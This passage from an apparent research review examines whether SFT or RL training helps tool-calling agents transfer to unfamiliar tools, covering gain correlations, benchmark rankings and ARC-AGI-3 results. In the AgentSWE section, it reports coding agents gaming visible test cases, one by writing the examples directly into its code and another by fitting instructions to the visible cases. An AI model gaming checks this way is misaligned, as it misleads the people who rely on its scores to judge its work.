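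*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) is a closer test of transfer. It compares the methods on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and several collections of tool calls. The SFT models, trained with LoRA (which adjusts a small set of added parameters), consistently did better on the collection used for training. GRPO had only a modest advantage on the other collections. This difference is much smaller than in the card game, and the two methods had not improved the models equally on the training data.

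Developers often use both SFT and RL. Chu and colleagues found that RL failed completely on the text card game without SFT first, because the original model rambled and the checker could not find its answers. Mehta and colleagues used SFT before RL on office tasks for a similar reason. Too much SFT is also a problem. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a model that had overfitted to the old card values, it never recovered its performance with the new ones. The SFT warm-up of Liu and colleagues showed that the choice of examples matters too.

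The SFT stage can also affect how a model uses tools without much changing its final score. *PRIOR* (2026) applied the same RL training to three models that had learned from different tool-use examples. All three ended with similar accuracy when they had tools, but one kept calling them often while the others increasingly avoided them. Learning from examples with longer chains of tool calls did not necessarily make a model keep using tools. An agent that has learned to avoid its tools could do badly on tasks that require them.

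To determine whether SFT or RL transfers better to unfamiliar tools, researchers would need to train the same base model on the same tasks with both methods. They should save checkpoints throughout training and compare those with equal held-in gains, for example 20 points each, because larger gains may themselves bring more transfer or more disruption. The SFT model should train for several passes over good solutions, so that it isn't compared during an early dip in performance.

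A third copy of the model could learn to imitate its own successful trajectories, collected afresh before each training pass. If it does as well as the RL model with new tools, the advantage comes from learning on-policy rather than from RL itself. The tests should include both renamed and entirely new tools, with the base model's score on each. Otherwise, a method that only preserves more of the base model's existing ability could appear to transfer better.

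## Whether results on familiar tasks predict results on unfamiliar ones

Matching SFT and RL models by held-in gain makes for a fair comparison, but many developers hope more simply that the model that improves most on familiar tasks will also do best on new ones. When training runs are compared, the link between held-in and held-out gains is weak or unstable. There is a fairly strong link, however, between finished models' scores on well-known benchmarks and their scores on new ones.

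### Gains within one training study

The usual measure of how closely two quantities move together is the correlation coefficient,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if there is no linear relationship. Xi and colleagues, who trained copies of one model in five text environments, give a held-in gain x and a mean held-out gain y for each copy. For the 7B model, the pairs in percentage points are (57.91, 4.75) for WebShop, (14.93, 5.91) for SearchQA, (47.25, 6.65) for TextCraft, (65.44, 3.13) for ALFWorld and (21.79, −3.23) for BabyAI. Then

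r = 98.4 / √(1,969.9 × 62.7) = 0.28

and the 3B model's pairs give 0.25. Taken at face value, ten more points in the 7B model's training environment go with half a point more elsewhere.

Five pairs are too few to show much, however. The 95% interval for the 7B correlation runs from about −0.80 to 0.93, so the relationship could be strongly negative or strongly positive. Without BabyAI, the correlation becomes −0.64. It is also negative (−0.19) if we measure the held-in gain as the share of the base model's failures that training removed, to account for some environments leaving less room to improve.

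Xi and colleagues trained copies of their models on only the easy tasks of each environment. Across the five environments, the copies' gains on easy tasks correlated with their gains on hard ones at 0.80 for the 7B model and 0.85 for the 3B model. However, each correlation is based on only five points, and both gains depend on how learnable an environment is.

### Gains from different training data

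The environments in the grid differ in almost every way. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, part of the OpenThoughts-Agent project. They started with an 8B model that had learned software repair by imitation, then trained it with RL on one of eight sources of tasks, keeping everything else the same. Their three core benchmarks cover software repair and command-line work. Five others, which they call out-of-distribution (OOD) and did not use in their experiments on the SFT data, cover code editing in several languages, function calls, medical records, general research and finance.

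The paper reports a "moderate ID / OOD decoupling" between task sources, where ID means in-distribution (familiar) and OOD means out-of-distribution (unfamiliar). It reports that tasks about correct code helped most on the core benchmarks, while broader tool-use tasks did comparatively well on the OOD benchmarks. Only one source, a set of exercises in writing short Python functions, ranked at the top on both.

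This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The paper has no table of out-of-distribution scores for the eight sources, and its core table only partly agrees with the description. A set of freelance jobs, one of the broader sources, ranks fourth on the core benchmarks, ahead of the two coding sources that supposedly lead there. The six lowest sources are within 2.1 points of one another, about the same as the 2.0-point spread among three near-repeats of a single run, so much of their order could be chance.

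The study provides clearer evidence about training reward, an even more familiar measure. Before RL, the model averaged 15.1% on the core benchmarks.

| Training source | Mean reward during training | Core average after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python functions | 0.47 → 0.51 at its peak | 21.7 |
| Mixed coding problems | 0.06 → 0.36 | 16.2 |
| Bugs from real projects | 0.21 → 0.46 | 15.6 |
| Freelance jobs | 0.54 → 0.73 | 15.3 |
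| Programming contests | 0.06 → 0.14 | 15.1 |

The source with the smallest rise in reward produced by far the largest gain on the benchmarks. Rises in reward aren't directly comparable across rows because the rewards come from different tasks, but a developer who chose the run with the steadiest progress would still have made a poor choice.

Raoof and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents learned to do. After training on Python functions, the agent explored more, and its average number of turns on software repairs rose from 40.5 to 53.3. After training on freelance jobs, it took fewer turns and corrected itself less often. That made it quicker on some finance tasks but didn't help much with software repair, which requires thoroughness. Later in the Python training, the extra exploration became excessive, and the agent spent so long reasoning that it ran out of time. Its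 reward on Python functions collapsed to about 0.14. The published model comes from before the collapse.

Larger models with the same core gain can have very different OOD gains. SWE-Lego and Nemotron-Terminal, from two other teams, both started from Qwen3-32B. The scores that Raoof and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 average about 33.5% for each model, 15 points above the base model. On the five OOD benchmarks, SWE-Lego gained 10.5 points and Nemotron-Terminal gained 19.3. Their training sets differed in content and size, with 18,000 examples for SWE-Lego and 264,000 for Nemotron-Terminal.

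But the same table holds the best evidence that gains on familiar tasks predict gains on unfamiliar ones. Across six models built from Qwen3-32B with different recipes, the correlation between core and OOD gains is 0.87, with a 95% interval from about 0.20 to 0.99. Raoof and colleagues' own model, whose data they chose using the core benchmarks, came first on both averages.

These results may differ from the grid's partly because the recipes vary in overall quality, with training sets ranging from a few thousand examples to hundreds of thousands, and because they all teach a model to work as an agent on a computer. In the grid, each copy learned only one small world. Several of the OOD tests also use the same command-line harness as the core tests, so learning to handle the harness would raise both scores.

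### Scores across finished models

For the second question, researchers usually compare how two benchmarks rank the same models. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks (the formula is exact if there are no ties). It equals 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated the correlation between models' results on every pair of 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test, for example, predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. If skills stay in their own domain, the high correlation across categories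 needs another explanation.

Other researchers have looked for a single ability behind scores on many benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component of a different set of scores accounted for about half the variance. These shares depend on which benchmarks and models the researchers included, but in both cases one dimension explained much more of the variance than any other.

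Epoch AI gives two reasons for caution about its correlations. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common, and those models may be years apart. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on nearly any test, which raises the correlation even if models of the same age rank differently on the two tests. A high correlation may therefore be less useful to a developer choosing between two current models.

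Rankings agree less consistently across agent benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports that an analysis called Exgentic found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six of them. The paper also describes a contest for industrial agents in which entrants could see their scores on public tasks before a test on hidden ones. The public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 for planning (20 entries) and −0.13 for execution (13 entries), where agents have to carry out the work. With so few entries, the true correlation for execution could be as high as about 0.45, so the public ranking may still have had some predictive value.

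How well one test predicts another seems to depend more on how closely their tasks match than on whether both are interactive. Model rankings on *AgentVQA* (2026), which tests the visual understanding that agents need, correlated only moderately with rankings on three existing non-interactive tests (0.67, 0.59 and 0.44). Yet rankings of 12 models on its spatial planning questions closely matched their rankings on the physical tasks of an interactive benchmark, with a correlation of 0.895. *PACE* (2026) gives a reason to expect such results. A software agent needs planning, code generation and verification, which cheaper tests already measure, so a well-chosen set of questions from those tests may predict how the agent will do.

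### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to a pure test of performance on unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of hand-built, turn-based games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. An agent has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Its predecessors, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use puzzles that need no exploration.

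When the test came out in March 2026, high scores on the older puzzles did not predict high scores on the new ones. Every frontier model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported, although models had effectively saturated ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. By November, the best models had nearly perfect scores. This selection comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model (release in 2026) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
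|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 91.3 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 81.7 | 2.6 |

Across the 19 entries with both scores, the rank correlation between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 is about 0.89. ARC-AGI-2 ranks the models well but predicts their ARC-AGI-3 scores poorly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 did slightly better than Gemini 4 Argon on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but failed most of the ARC-AGI-3 games, while Argon solved nearly all of them.

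The harness accounts for some of these gaps. GPT-6 Astra, a version of the GPT-6 model that OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize announced then that it would start reporting both kinds of result, so GPT-5.6's July score may come from the standard harness. Even with that harness, Astra scored more than twice the summer record of 30.2%.

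These results show that language models can act well in at least some environments they have not practised in. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of hidden games, kept track of them in a compact notation of its own and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. However, the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and a model that masters them might still mishandle a company's refund policy. The format and 25 environments were also public for months before the high scores appeared, so developers could have trained on similar games. The scores also do not show which part of a model's training was responsible.

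The best model on unfamiliar games is not necessarily the best on other tasks. R&D World reported that GPT-6 Astra came third on Artificial Analysis's general index of model intelligence in September, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

### How both answers can be true

A simple model reconciles the two sets of evidence. Suppose that a model's score on a test is the sum of a general ability g, which counts equally on every test, and a specific part u, which counts on that test alone. If the specific parts are independent and vary equally, the correlation between any two tests is

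r = Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(u))

Finished models differ greatly in size, age and development budget, so their general ability (g) varies a lot. If g has an invented standard deviation of 15 points, and the part of a score specific to each test (u) has one of 8, the correlation between scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks is 225 / (225 + 64) = 0.78. A training study starts from one base model, and its copies differ mostly in what they were then trained on. If the standard deviation of g is then only 3 points and that of u is still 8, the correlation falls to 9 / (9 + 64) = 0.12, even though the tests and the nature of skill are the same.

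The model also explains why results for the six recipes applied to Qwen3-32B could look more like those for finished models than those for the copies in the grid. Recipes that include different amounts of general agent training will produce different values of g, even from the same base model.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why finished models vary along one main dimension. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies many tasks, and training that improves it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but every large developer trains its models in all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce nearly the same benchmark scores, so high correlations between finished models don't show that training on one task helps with another.

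In the second, much smaller component of its data, Epoch AI found a hint that a model's strengths depend on what its developer focuses on. Models at one end of this component did well on agent tasks and comparatively badly on vision and the hardest mathematics, and the five most extreme were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit apparently didn't extend to advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence because the component was only borderline significant. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

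Researchers could test more directly whether training improved general ability or mainly performance on the trained tasks by looking at the part of a score that general ability leaves unexplained. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale by combining results from models that took different sets of tests. Epoch AI uses the resulting index to draw a curve for each benchmark, showing the score expected from a model at a given overall level. Suppose a developer trains a model heavily on shopping tasks and its index rises. If its score on an unrelated, newly built hospital benchmark rises as far as the curve predicts, the training improved something general, but if that score doesn't change, the higher index mostly reflects shopping.

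### When builders fit the examples

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests the agents that models build. A coding agent, the builder, receives a written requirement and writes a program around a fixed language model, for instance to translate scientific PDFs. No model's parameters change, so the benchmark doesn't measure the effects of training. The builder can try its program on two example cases, and the researchers then run the finished program on six hidden ones.

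In 11 of the 50 runs in which a builder created an agent from scratch, the agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples at the end of development. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them had the two examples written directly into its code.

The gap exists partly because the hidden cases were designed to cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so they are broader as well as new. Many programs also failed simply because they crashed or ran out of time. Of 270 hidden runs that the researchers traced across all the created agents, 58% failed an initial check, nearly always for one of these two reasons.

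In a second part of the benchmark, the builder improves a working agent. This part is closer to an ordinary holdout because the visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. The average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and wrote instructions for the categories it could see. Its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

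The researchers kept whichever version scored highest on the visible cases, which favours versions that scored well by luck as well as those that work only on similar cases. Selecting versions this way is also common in model training. The study provides no evidence about whether a language model's reasoning transfers, but it illustrates how a score used to choose a version can overstate how well that version will do on new cases.

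### What an in-distribution holdout can tell a developer

A good score on new tasks from the training environment shows that the model learned more than the answers to its training tasks. The results from easy and hard tasks suggest it will probably also handle somewhat harder tasks in the same environment. If the model will be used only there, these results may be all the developer needs.

How well results on familiar tasks predict results on unfamiliar ones depends partly on the measure used. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on household tasks in ALFWorld. The model's loss on held-out examples (how poorly it predicted their text) reached its minimum within the first few passes through the data and then rose. Its success rate often kept improving long after that, on both familiar and harder tasks, so stopping at the lowest loss would often have missed the best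 version.

Held-out tasks from the training environment are much less useful for choosing between models that will face unfamiliar tools. Pang and Wang's two models were about equally accurate on familiar puzzles, but one was four times as accurate as the other when the functions changed the length of the string. More training can widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, longer training in one environment raised the score there but increased the average loss elsewhere. In *DIVE*, quadrupling the search examples added only about a point on outside benchmarks.

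To measure performance on new tools, a developer therefore needs a second holdout with different tools, used only after the choices are final. It should resemble the intended work, since closely matched tests seem to predict one another best. It also has to be large. If the base model and the trained model each succeed about half the time, the standard error of the difference on n tasks is √(0.5 / n), treating the two scores as independent. For a five-point gain to reach two standard errors, n must be about 800. Running both models on the same tasks and comparing them task by task usually reduces that number, but a holdout of 40 or 100 tasks is still too small to detect most gains of the size that these studies report.
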